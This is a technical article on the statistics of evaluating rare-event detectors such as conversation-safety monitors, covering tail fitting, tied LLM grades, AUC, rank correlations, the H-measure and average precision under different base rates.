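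Li and Yu need γ to calculate a confidence interval for recall. The threshold for a given false-alarm rate F comes from a limited number of harmless cases, so its true false-alarm rate will differ slightly from F. Where the ROC curve is steep, that small difference causes a large error in recall. The slope of the curve is γ × recall / F. In simulations with up to 10,000 people, split evenly between the groups, their 95% intervals contained the true recall between 95% and 99.6% of the time. Intervals based on a slope estimated from the two densities contained it as little as 85% of the time.

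These results cover little of the far tail. The lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations was about 0.4%, which left around 20 people from the comparison group above the threshold. The theory also assumes that each group remains a fixed share of a growing sample, whereas a detector's test set may contain 100 harmful cases and a million harmless ones. The error then comes mainly from the number of harmful cases above the threshold.

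In Li and Yu's real example, the estimates also become uncertain quickly further into the tail. They analysed an experiment in Ecuador that offered school students lottery tickets for completing online lessons, with nearly 6,000 students in the comparison. The offer raised by 2.6 percentage points the share of students whose study time exceeded the control group's top-5% mark, with an interval from 1.1 to 4.2. At the top-1% mark, the gain was 0.7 points and the interval reached zero.

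An evaluator has to assume a shape for the tail beyond the most extreme scores in the data. Extreme value theory suggests the generalized Pareto distribution, which approximates the scores above a high enough level for many common distributions. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) uses it to keep the share of missed harmful cases below 1 in N when there are only N harmful cases to learn from. The paper fits the tail to roughly the √N most extreme scores, so with 100 harmful cases the fit would use about 10 scores.

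Gruffaz and colleagues assume that the tail is not heavy, because allowing for a heavy one could put the threshold so far out that the detector would clear no harmless cases. They also warn that the fit can be unstable in small samples, and that lognormal scores approach the fitted shape too slowly to meet the conditions of their main theorem. Gao does not extrapolate, and sets no threshold for a monitor if the data cannot support one. Gao's approach seems better for estimating recall from a few dozen harmful cases, but fitting a tail is more defensible for setting a threshold from harmless cases, which are plentiful.

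### Checking a set of scores

The evaluator should begin by plotting, for each class, the share of scores above t against t, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power-law tail appears as a straight line with slope −a or −b, and an exponential tail bends sharply downward. A lognormal tail also bends, but so gradually that it can look straight over a short range. For a standard lognormal distribution, the slope steepens only from about −2.4 at the top 2.3% of scores to about −3.3 at the top 0.13%.

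The vertical gap between the two lines is the logarithm of R / F. The running example's monitor needs an R / F of 9,999 to reach 50% precision, so the harmful line must be four powers of ten above the harmless one. With 100 harmful cases, the harmful line stops at 1%, and extending it further is extrapolation. A second plot, of recall against the false-alarm rate on logarithmic axes, has slope γ and doesn't depend on the units of the scores.

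The next thing to look for is lumps, where many cases share one score. They are common when a language model grades suspicion from 0 to 10. Suppose 40 harmful and 100 harmless conversations get a 10, and 30 harmful and 3,000 harmless ones get a 9. A team that can read 200 false alarms has no threshold that uses its whole budget, because flagging only the 10s produces 100 false alarms and flagging the 9s as well produces 3,100. Writing "at least 9" instead of "above 9" in the monitor's code is enough to cause that jump. Gao's rule is to raise an alarm only if the score is strictly above the threshold, so ties can't push the false-alarm rate over the budget.

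*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes the usual method of drawing an ROC plot, which calculates one point for each distinct score and joins the points with lines. A lump of tied scores therefore appears as a long straight segment. An operator can reach the points between the ends of that segment only by choosing among the tied cases at random. Here the team could read a random one in 30 of the conversations graded 9, which would use up the other 100 false alarms and find one more harmful conversation.

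Language models' confidence ratings cluster heavily. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher. The ratings still separated right from wrong answers slightly better than chance, with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.68, but this came from the few answers outside this cluster.

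Cacioli rejects a set of ratings if it has fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of them are on the same side of the midpoint. The 95% rule makes sense for trivia, but it would reject nearly every good monitor for rare events, because such a monitor should give almost all conversations a low score. A cluster of scores at the bottom of the scale does little harm because no usable threshold is that low.

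Counting the cases tied at the threshold is more informative than counting distinct scores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for scores calculated from the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible verdicts. One set of results had only 137 distinct scores, but only two cases were tied at the cutoff for reviewing the top 5%. The largest tie at any cutoff the paper reports contained 56 cases.

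Developers can often break up a lump of tied scores in the same way, by using the probabilities behind the grades. Taking only a model's most likely grade discards information, so *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the average grade weighted by probability instead. Suppose a model gives two conversations a 60% chance of deserving a 2, and puts the other 40% on grade 1 for one conversation and on grade 9 for the other. The most likely grade is 2 for both, but the averages are 1.6 and 4.8. Commercial services typically return probabilities for only the 20 or so most likely tokens, but *Auditing the Judge* found that this limit changed the AUC by less than 0.0001. In *B-CARE* (2026), a score for spotting a classifier's mistakes had only seven possible values, and breaking its ties with a finer score raised the AUC to about 0.77–0.79.

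Changing the scale in the prompt is less dependable. When Cacioli asked for one of ten named levels of confidence instead of a number, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the trivia questions right. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models' grades agreed best with people's on a scale of 0 to 5 and worst on a scale of 0 to 10. But that result concerns agreement over all grades, and a scale with six values would probably create even larger ties at the top.

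If the tails look straight on the plot, the evaluator can estimate each tail's slope, a, with the Hill estimator, which averages ln(score / u) over the k scores above some high level u and inverts the result. This works because, for a power-law tail, ln(score / u) is exponential with mean 1/a. If the scores above u = 10 are 12, 15, 20, 40 and 100, the average is 0.99 and the estimate of a is 1.0. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, which is 0.45 here. Reducing it to 10% of the estimate requires 100 scores above u. Since the estimate depends on u, it is worth plotting it for many values of k and trusting it only where it is stable.

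The Hill estimate changes when the scores are transformed, and squaring every score halves it. To avoid this when estimating γ, the evaluator can replace each harmful case's score with v, the share of harmless cases that outscore it, as Li and Yu do in their tail theory. If k harmful cases have v below some small share u, then k divided by the sum of ln(u / v) over those cases estimates γ. With 18 such cases and a true γ of 0.25, the standard error is about 0.06, less than half that of the halving method. A harmful case that outscores all n harmless ones has v = 0, which makes the logarithm infinite. The evaluator can set its v to 1/n in the sum and leave the case out of k.

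Finally, someone should read the highest-scoring cases labelled harmless, because some may be harmful. Suppose an evaluator takes 100,000 conversations from ordinary traffic and labels them all harmless. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 10 are harmful. If the monitor has a recall of 0.8 and a true false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it flags 10 harmless conversations and 8 harmful ones. The evaluator records 18 false alarms, nearly double the true number. A monitor with the same true false-alarm rate but a recall of 0.4 would have only 14 recorded, so the mislabelling inflates the better monitor's measured rate more. Reading the top cases may also reveal that most are copies of one message. In that case, the tail contains far less independent evidence than the number of cases suggests, and standard errors calculated as if the cases were independent will be too small.

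## Measuring how well the scores rank cases

Before choosing a threshold, an evaluator can measure how well a detector's scores rank the cases. The usual measure is AUC for binary events and a rank correlation for events that vary in severity. Neither gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, where a rare-event detector has to do well.

### AUC as a count of pairs

AUC is the fraction of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless test case in which the harmful case scores higher, with a tie counted as half. For example, if a monitor ranks eight conversations and the three harmful ones come first, third and sixth, they outscore five, four and two harmless conversations respectively. That makes 11 of the 15 pairs, so the AUC is 0.73.

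This count equals the area under the ROC curve. As we go down the ranking, the curve moves up by 1/3 at each harmful conversation and right by 1/5 at each harmless one. Each move to the right adds a strip of area 1/5 wide, and the strip's height is the recall so far, which is the share of harmful conversations that outscore that harmless one. The areas of the strips therefore add up to the share of pairs in the right order.

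Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data* that AUC is also the share of harmless cases that score below a harmful case, averaged over all harmful cases. In the running example, an AUC of 0.99 means that a harmful conversation has, on average, about 10,000 harmless ones above it. If all 100 harmful conversations rank just below 10,000 harmless ones, a team that reads the 200 highest-scoring conversations a day finds none of them.

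AUC depends on which harmless cases are in the test, though not on the base rate. If a tester doubles the number of harmless cases by adding ones that score below every harmful case, an AUC of 0.80 rises to 0.90. Baddeley and colleagues describe a similar effect in ecology, where the AUC of a model that predicts where a species lives can change markedly with the boundaries of the study region.

### From AUC to rank correlation

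Evaluators sometimes report a rank correlation between the scores and the yes/no label. If no scores are tied, this correlation equals (2 × AUC − 1) multiplied by a factor that depends on the base rate.

Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation between two sets of ranks. Ranking a yes/no label only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which doesn't affect the correlation, so ρ is the correlation between the label and the rank of the score. With P harmful and N harmless cases, and rank 1 for the lowest score, the mean rank is N × AUC + (P + 1)/2 for harmful cases and P × (1 − AUC) + (N + 1)/2 for harmless cases. The difference is (P + N)(AUC − ½), or AUC − ½ when divided by the total number of cases.

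The covariance of a yes/no label with any other quantity is π(1 − π) times the difference between the two group means, here π(1 − π)(AUC − ½). The label has a standard deviation of √(π(1 − π)). The ranks, as shares of the list, are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a standard deviation of 1/√12. Dividing the covariance by both gives

ρ = 2√3 × √(π(1 − π)) × (AUC − ½).

Kendall's τ counts the pairs of cases that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by a number of pairs. Two cases with the same label have no right order, so only harmful–harmless pairs count. A share AUC of them agree and a share 1 − AUC disagree, which leaves 2AUC − 1. Versions of the measure differ in what they divide by. Somers' D divides by the number of harmful–harmless pairs, so

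D = 2AUC − 1.

The version called τ-b divides by the geometric mean of two counts: the pairs with different scores, which is all of them, and the pairs with different labels, which is about a share 2π(1 − π). Therefore

τ-b ≈ √(2π(1 − π)) × (2AUC − 1).

| Base rate | ρ, perfect detector | τ-b, perfect detector | ρ, AUC of 0.8 | D, AUC of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
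| 1 in 100 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.6 |

Values of ρ or τ-b from test sets with different base rates are not comparable. A perfect detector of a one-in-1,000 event has a Spearman correlation of only 0.055, while a nearly useless detector with an AUC of 0.55 scores 0.087 when tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. A reader who knows the base rate can solve the formula for AUC. At one in 1,000, a reported ρ of 0.03 corresponds to a respectable AUC of 0.77. On a single test set with untied scores, all these measures put detectors in the same order, so reporting several of them adds no information about which ranks cases better.

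### When severity is graded

Rank correlation is more useful when cases differ in severity. Suppose reviewers could order a million conversations from least to most harmful. A "top-blind" monitor scatters the worst 0.1% at random through its ranking and orders the rest perfectly. A "top-only" monitor ranks the worst 0.1% above all the others but orders the conversations within each group at random.

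Spearman's ρ equals 1 minus six times the average squared displacement, where displacement is the distance between a case's two positions as a share of the list. A case that belongs at the top and lands at random has an average squared displacement of 1/3, and the other cases hardly move. The top-blind monitor therefore has

ρ ≈ 1 − 6 × 0.001 × 1/3 = 0.998.

For the top-only monitor, it is easier to use an equivalent formula, in which ρ is 12 times the average product of a case's distances from the middle of the two lists. The randomly ordered cases contribute almost nothing. The worst 0.1% are about half a list above the middle in both, so

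ρ ≈ 12 × 0.001 × ½ × ½ = 0.003.

Kendall's τ gives almost the same result, at 0.998 for the top-blind monitor and 0.002 for the top-only monitor. Yet a team that reads the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations would find all of the worst 1,000 with the top-only monitor and about one of them with the top-blind monitor. If only the worst 0.1% count as harmful, the top-only monitor has an AUC of 1 and the top-blind monitor has 0.5.

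The top-blind monitor could still be useful, because the 1,000 conversations it ranks highest are mostly those ranked 1,001 to 2,000 by severity. If severity has a power-law tail in which the share of cases above x is 1/x², those conversations contain about 41% as much total harm as the worst 1,000. If severity drops sharply after the worst 1,000, they contain almost none. Rank correlation is the same in both cases, because replacing severity with ranks discards the size of the differences.

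Rank correlation ignores the sizes of scores, so no single case can influence it much. If two lists of 1,000 cases are identical except that one puts the other's top case last, ρ is 1 − 6/1,001 = 0.994, however extreme that case's score. This robustness is a drawback when evaluating a detector, because missing the worst case in 1,000 lowers ρ by only 0.006. Rank correlation suits questions about the whole order, such as whether a cheap monitor could replace an expensive one in sorting every case. Lombardo adds that ranks help when the numbers come from sources that aren't consistent with one another.

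### Correlations that give more weight to the top

Several measures are meant to correct this by giving more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. The evaluator has to choose how much more, and that choice can determine which detector is rated best.

To compute AP correlation, a measure from research on search engines, the evaluator goes down the monitor's list from second place onward. At each place, they find the share of the cases above that really are more severe than the case in that place. They then average these shares, double the result and subtract 1. A wrong case above second place lowers that place's share from 1 to 0, while one wrong case above the thousandth place lowers its share by only about a thousandth. But every place counts equally in the average, so the first 1,000 places of a million still get only 0.1% of the weight. The evaluator also has to choose which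 list to go down. Using the severity list instead lowers the top-blind monitor's AP correlation from 0.998 to 0.987.

Rank-biased overlap compares the tops of the two lists. For each depth d, it takes the share of the monitor's first d cases that are also among the d most severe, then averages these shares with weights (1 − p)p^(d−1). The result is the average overlap a reader would see if they continued to the next case with probability p after each one. Such a reader stops after 1/(1 − p) cases on average, so a team that reads 200 a day might choose p = 0.995, which puts about 85% of the weight on the first 200 places. The next table uses p = 0.999, for a team that reads 1,000 a day.

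| Measure | Top-blind monitor | Top-only monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.998 | 0.003 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| AP correlation | 0.998 | 0.007 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.15 | 0.48 |

Of these four measures, only rank-biased overlap gives a higher score to the monitor that finds the worst cases. The top-only monitor would score 0.85 if it also put those cases in the right order.

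Weighted versions of Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ give each case a weight based on its rank. Suppose two lists rank the same three cases, and ranks 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Each case's weight is the sum of its weights from the two lists, and each pair's weight is the product of its two cases' weights. If the lists differ only in the order of the top two cases, weighted τ is −0.06. If they differ only in the order of the bottom two, it is 0.66. Ordinary τ is 0.33 for either swap.

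Lombardo describes two common formulas for the weight of rank i. The first, used in this example, is 1/i. The top ranks' share of the total weight shrinks as the list grows, so the top 200 hold 60% in a list of 10,000 but 41% in a list of a million. The second is 1/(i + n₀)², where the evaluator chooses n₀. In a long list, the top n₀ ranks hold about half the weight, so n₀ = 200 would suit a team that reads 200 cases.

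The evaluator also has to choose how to combine a case's weights from the two lists. Lombardo warns that multiplying them hides a swap between a top case and a low one, because the low rank makes the product negligible. Such a swap includes the worst kind of miss, where the detector ranks a severe case near the bottom. With 1/i weights and a million cases, ranking the most severe case last instead of first cuts its combined weight to a millionth if the weights are multiplied, but only by about half if they are added. Addition is therefore the better choice here.

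A weighted τ of zero also no longer means "no relationship". In the three-case example, weighted τ averages −0.04 over the six possible orders. Lombardo proposes a rescaling that restores an average of zero, using random simulation to estimate the quantities needed for long lists. The rescaling makes the values easier to interpret, but it never reverses the order of two results calculated with the same settings and list length, so it doesn't change which detector scores higher on a given test set.

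### Ranking training records by privacy risk

Research on privacy attacks offers a practical test of whether rank correlation and top-of-the-list measures agree. A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Strong attacks require training many extra "shadow" models, some with the record and some without, which takes a lot of computation. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) looked for a low-compute way to find the records most at risk.

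They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset and recorded its error on each picture after each of 100 passes through the data. Their score, LT-IQR, is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of a picture's errors. They also ran LiRA, a strong attack that identifies training data, with 256 shadow models. They counted a picture as vulnerable if LiRA identified it as training data at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 2,435 pictures qualified. They then measured precision among the 250 pictures with the highest LT-IQR scores, and the Spearman correlation between the LT-IQR and LiRA rankings.

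| Score | Precision in the top 250 | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| LT-IQR | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Final error | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Model's confidence | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Gradient size, parameters | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gradient size, input | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| SHAP values (feature importance) | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The two measures agree on the best method here and in the study's four other combinations of model and dataset. They disagree on lower ranks, where final error comes second by precision and fifth by Spearman. But a difference of 0.01 in precision is only two or three pictures out of 250, well within chance. Because the best method won clearly, the agreement is weak evidence that either measure would identify the best method when the methods perform more similarly. The event was also not especially rare, since about 10% of the pictures were vulnerable.

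The same study shows that AUC can stay the same even when detection at a low false-alarm rate changes greatly. Another attack, Attack R, had an AUC of 0.66 with either 128 or 32 shadow models. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified 4.2% of the training pictures with 128 shadow models and, to three decimal places, none with 32.

In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) tested scores that need only one trained model. They compared each score's ranking with LiRA's success rate on each record over 200 shadow models. On CIFAR-10, all six scores had similar Spearman correlations, between 0.808 and 0.821. The "full influence" score, which estimates how much a record affected the whole network, had the highest correlation, but on average its top 0.1% contained none of the 0.1% most vulnerable records. A simpler score based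 only on the network's last layer had a correlation of 0.814, and its top 0.1% contained 15% of them.

The top 0.1% is only about 25 records, but the last-layer score also led in the top 1%, by 26% to 15%. Dorseuil and colleagues explain that Spearman's correlation mostly reflects the many records on which LiRA does little better than chance, and the order of those records hardly matters. The score with the highest Spearman correlation also found the most of the top 1% in only four of their eight combinations of data and model. In two of the other four, the two winning scores were close variants of the same last-layer formula.

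### Hand's objection to AUC

The objections so far concern where AUC places weight. In *Measuring classifier performance* (2009), the statistician David Hand raised a different one, arguing that AUC is incoherent as a measure of how well a detector classifies cases because it weights misclassification costs differently for each detector.

Let c be the loss from a false alarm and 1 − c the loss from a miss, with the two losses scaled to sum to 1. If a case has probability q of being harmful, raising an alarm has an expected loss of (1 − q)c, and not raising one has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Raising an alarm has the lower expected loss when q is greater than c. If q rises with the score, the best threshold is therefore the score at which q equals c.

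An evaluator who doesn't know c could average the cost over many values of it, using the best threshold for each. Suppose the evaluator draws these values by picking random cases and setting c to each one's chance of being harmful. Write h and g for the densities of harmful and harmless scores, so that c = πh / (πh + (1 − π)g). The expected cost from the decision section is π(1 − R)(1 − c) + (1 − π)Fc. Multiplying it by the density of all scores, πh + (1 − π)g, gives

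π(1 − π) × [(1 − R)g + Fh].

Summing either (1 − R)g or Fh over all thresholds gives the chance that a random harmless case outscores a random harmful one, which is 1 − AUC. The average cost is therefore 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC). Ranking detectors by AUC is the same as ranking them by this average cost, but each detector's own scores determine the values of c used in its average.

Suppose two monitors each put 80 of the 100 harmful conversations into a suspicious group, which contains 160 conversations for one monitor and 8,000 for the other. In the group of 160, the chance of harm is 50%, so AUC evaluates that monitor partly as if a miss were as bad as a false alarm. In the group of 8,000, the chance is 1%, so AUC evaluates the other monitor partly as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm depends on the harm, not on which monitor is used.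 *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, a 2012 follow-up, compares varying this ratio by monitor to letting the measuring instrument depend on the object being measured.

For rare events, these implied costs are also extreme. In the running example, the chance of harm averages 0.0001 over all cases (the base rate), so at most 1% of cases can have a chance of 0.01 or more. At least 99% of the weight in AUC's average therefore falls on costs where a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

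Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages the lowest achievable cost over a distribution of c that is the same for every detector, then rescales the result so that a perfect detector gets 1 and a useless one gets 0. He proposed reporting it twice, once with a distribution based on the researcher's own view of the costs and once with a standard one, Beta(2,2), which has density 6c(1 − c) and peaks at equal costs. Beta(2,2) puts only 0.03% of its weight on costs where a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so for most rare-event detectors it errs in the opposite direction from AUC. The 2012 follow-up replaced this standard with an asymmetric distribution for unbalanced problems. An operator who thinks a miss is between 100 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm can put all the weight on values of c between 1/1,001 and 1/101.

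In 2011, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. Hand's derivation assumes that the operator picks the best threshold for each c. They drop this assumption. As *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) summarizes their result, if thresholds follow a suitable distribution instead and all values of c are equally likely, the expected cost is a linear function of AUC. For example, if the operator uses the score of a random case as the threshold, whatever the costs, the expected cost is

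(π² + (1 − π)²)/4 + π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

AUC is the only term in this formula that depends on the detector, so a higher AUC always means a lower expected cost, and Hand's charge that AUC is incoherent no longer holds. But an operator who sets thresholds this way flags half of all cases on average, or 500,000 conversations a day in the running example, so AUC is still not a sensible measure for rare events.

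The dispute is mainly about what the operator will know when setting the threshold. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend choosing a way of setting thresholds that matches the available information about costs and base rates, then comparing detectors by expected loss. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) rejects the H-measure for a different reason, calling its assumptions about costs arbitrary, though it also considers AUC of limited value for evaluating classifiers.

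Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, accept that averaging over thresholds is useful when the threshold is unknown at the time of choosing a detector, but warn that it may rank detectors wrongly if only a small range of thresholds is practical. A rare-event monitor with a fixed limit on false alarms can use only a small range, so its evaluator has little reason to average over the whole curve. Partial AUC still counts pairs but uses only the harmless cases with the highest scores.

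## Measuring precision and recall together

Average precision, the usual summary of the precision-recall curve, gives more weight to the top of the ranking than AUC does, and many researchers recommend it for rare events. But it changes with the base rate, so values from different test sets are rarely comparable.

### Computing average precision

In the AUC example with eight conversations, the harmful ones ranked first, third and sixth. To draw the precision-recall curve, we go down the ranking and calculate precision and recall after each conversation.

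| Conversations read | Harmful ones found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Precision drops at each harmless conversation and recovers at each harmful one, which gives the curve a sawtooth shape. Precision ends at 3/8, the base rate of the test set, because the lowest threshold flags everything.

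Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where harmful cases appear. Here it is (1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72. If there are n harmful cases and the k-th of them is at rank r_k, then

AP = (1/n) × (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + n/r_n).

Recall rises by 1/n at each of the n harmful cases and stays level in between. AP is therefore the total area of n rectangles, each 1/n wide and as tall as the precision at that case. It is also the expected precision for a reviewer who reads down the list until they have found k harmful cases, where k is picked at random from 1 to n.

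### Joining the points and handling ties

Some software joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines. This is correct for an ROC curve, because flagging a random fraction of a group of tied cases adds hits and false alarms in a fixed proportion. Precision doesn't follow a straight line, because it divides the hits by a number of alarms that is growing too. Write TP for hits and FP for false alarms. After x of the extra hits between point A and point B, precision is

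(TP_A + x) / (TP_A + x + FP_A + x(FP_B − FP_A) / (TP_B − TP_A)).

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives this formula for joining two points.

The difference is large when many cases share a score. In the earlier example of a language model that grades suspicion from 0 to 10, 40 harmful and 100 harmless conversations got a 10, and 30 harmful and 3,000 harmless ones got a 9. Precision is 40/140 = 0.29 if only the 10s are flagged and 70/3,170 = 0.02 if the 9s are flagged too. A straight line between these two points gives a precision of 0.15 at the halfway recall of 0.55. Flagging all the 10s and a random half of the 9s would reach that recall with, on average, 55 hits and 1,600 false alarms, a precision of 0.03.

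If the other 30 harmful conversations get a 0, along with the rest of the million, the three common methods give these areas:

| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 | 0.31 |
| Curves from the formula | 0.13 |
| Average precision | 0.12 |

AP treats a tie as a single step, so every harmful conversation graded 9 counts with a precision of 0.02, the precision the operator would get by flagging the whole group. Most of the error in the straight-line figure comes from the starting point, since no threshold achieves a precision above 0.29. If no scores are tied, the choice between AP and straight lines matters much less, unless there are very few harmful cases. In the example with eight conversations, straight lines give 0.68 instead of 0.72.

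*Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compared ten tools that researchers had used in an estimated 3,000 or more published studies. For one classifier of blood cells, the tools gave six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. That classifier only labelled each cell yes or no, so nearly all its scores were tied. In a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first under three combinations of tool and method and last under seven. Most of the tools agreed on AUC.

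One of the tools, PerfMeas, breaks ties by the order of the cases in the input file. If the file lists the harmful cases first, a monitor that gives every case the same score could appear perfect. Chen and colleagues advise against joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines, and ask researchers to name the tool, its version and the method. Scikit-learn, a popular Python library, can compute the area under the curve using straight lines or average precision, so naming the tool doesn't identify the method.

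### Counting hits among the top k

A team that reviews a fixed number of cases, k, needs only one point on the curve. Hits at k is the number of harmful cases among the k highest-scoring ones, and precision at k is that number divided by k. With 100 harmful conversations and k = 200, even a perfect monitor has a precision at k of 0.5. If the conversations were ordered randomly, the team would find on average 200π = 0.02 harmful ones a day, or one every 50 days.

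If k falls inside a tie, the evaluator can calculate the expected number of hits. With the grades above, a team that reads 200 conversations reads all 140 of the 10s and 60 of the 9s. Forty of the 10s and about 1% of the 9s are harmful, so the expected number of hits is 40 + 60 × 30/3,030 ≈ 40.6.

When the number of cases flagged, k, equals the number of harmful cases, there are as many false alarms as misses, so precision and recall are equal. *VAE-Inf* (2026) uses this cutoff to compare fraud detectors that have no threshold. In its credit card data, 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so it flags the top 0.17%.

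The value of k has to change with the size of the test set. The top 200 of a million conversations is the top 0.02%, which is only two conversations in a test set of 10,000. If the test set also contains too many harmful cases, the evaluator should instead look for the threshold that would flag k of the N cases in real traffic, where

πR + (1 − π)F = k / N.

Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 100,000 harmless conversations, and at some threshold the monitor flags 60 of the harmful ones and 14 of the harmless ones. On the running example's traffic, that threshold would flag 60 harmful and 140 harmless conversations a day, 200 in total. Hits at 200 would therefore be about 60, and precision at 200 about 0.3.

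### Converting to another base rate

A monitor with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 0.99 if half the test cases are harmful, and 0.07 at a base rate of 0.1%. An evaluator who has only the published precision and the test set's base rate can convert one value into the other. Writing the odds of p as p / (1 − p),

new odds of precision = old odds of precision × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

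In the half-harmful test set, the odds that an alarm is correct are 80 to 1. If only 1 in 1,000 examples is harmful, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/999, so the odds that an alarm is correct fall to 80 to 999, which is a precision of 7.4%.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, apply the same correction to counts. To get the precision at a base rate of π₀ from a test set with a base rate of π, they multiply the number of false alarms by

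π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)).

In this example, each false alarm counts as 999. Applying this weight at every threshold converts the whole precision-recall curve, and therefore AP. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, used this relationship to predict a classifier's curve on 500 positive and 5,000 negative cases from its results on 5,000 of each. The prediction agreed well with the measured curve.

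The conversion can't supply information that the test set lacks. If a monitor flags none of 1,000 harmless test cases, its converted precision is 100% at any base rate. But its true false-alarm rate could easily be 0.3%, which would make its precision 21% at a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 0.8.

The next table shows how much AP depends on the base rate. The monitor outputs only yes or no, and its recall stays at 0.8 and its false-alarm rate at 1% throughout.

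| Base rate | AP | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.89 | 0.895 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.36 | 0.895 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.895 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.895 |

The chance level of AP is π. If scores carry no information, the flagged cases are a random sample at every threshold, so a share π of them are harmful. A detector that gives every case the same score has an AP of exactly π. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses π as its baseline.

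A random order has an average AP above the base rate π, because a harmful case near the top raises AP more than one near the bottom lowers it. With a single harmful case among 1,000, the average is 0.0075, over seven times π. With 100 among a million, it is 0.00011, close to the base rate of 0.0001.

An AP of 0.1 is therefore no better than chance if one case in ten is harmful, but a thousand times better than chance if one in 10,000 is. Dividing AP by π doesn't make values comparable either, since the same monitor scores 1.8 times chance in the top row of the table and 64 times chance in the bottom row. Siblini and colleagues describe a fraud detector whose AP fell over a period in which fraud also became rarer. Because it was impossible to tell from the raw values whether the detector had become worse, Siblini and colleagues recommend converting each period's AP to one reference base rate.

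The base rate can also change which detector has the higher AP. Suppose one yes-or-no detector has a recall of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and another has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The second has the higher AP on a test set where half the examples are harmful (0.93 versus 0.75), but the first has the higher AP at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 (0.17 versus 0.004). Evaluators should therefore convert AP to the base rate expected in actual use before comparing detectors.

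### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object that AP takes an ordinary mean of precision values, whereas F1, a common score for a single threshold, takes a harmonic mean of precision and recall. They rescale both quantities:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision),

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall).

Each gain is 0 when the original value is π and 1 when the original value is 1. After this rescaling, points can validly be joined by straight lines, and Flach and Kull show that the area under the new curve corresponds to an expected F1 score. In their experiments, the area under the ordinary precision-recall curve could easily be higher for models with a lower expected F1.

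For rare events, both gains are nearly always close to 1. Williams shows that precision gain equals 1 − F/R. In the running example, the stricter threshold (recall R = 0.6, false-alarm rate F = 0.02%) raises precision from 0.8% to 23%, but precision gain only from 0.988 to 0.9997. Siblini and colleagues call the area "hardly usable" in extremely imbalanced settings. The statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) reimplements the measure because the original software had not been maintained for years.

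### The case for precision-recall measures

The best-known argument for these measures comes from Saito and Rehmsmeier. They simulated two detectors, each with an AUC of 0.8, one good at the top of the ranking and one poor there. The detectors' score distributions produce the same two curves compared earlier, the power law with γ = 0.25 and the payment gaps. The next table gives the AP implied by each curve. Its first two rows use the simulation's class ratios, and the third uses the running example's base rate.

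| Base rate | AP, power law | AP, payment gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 1 in 11 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.056 | 0.0003 |

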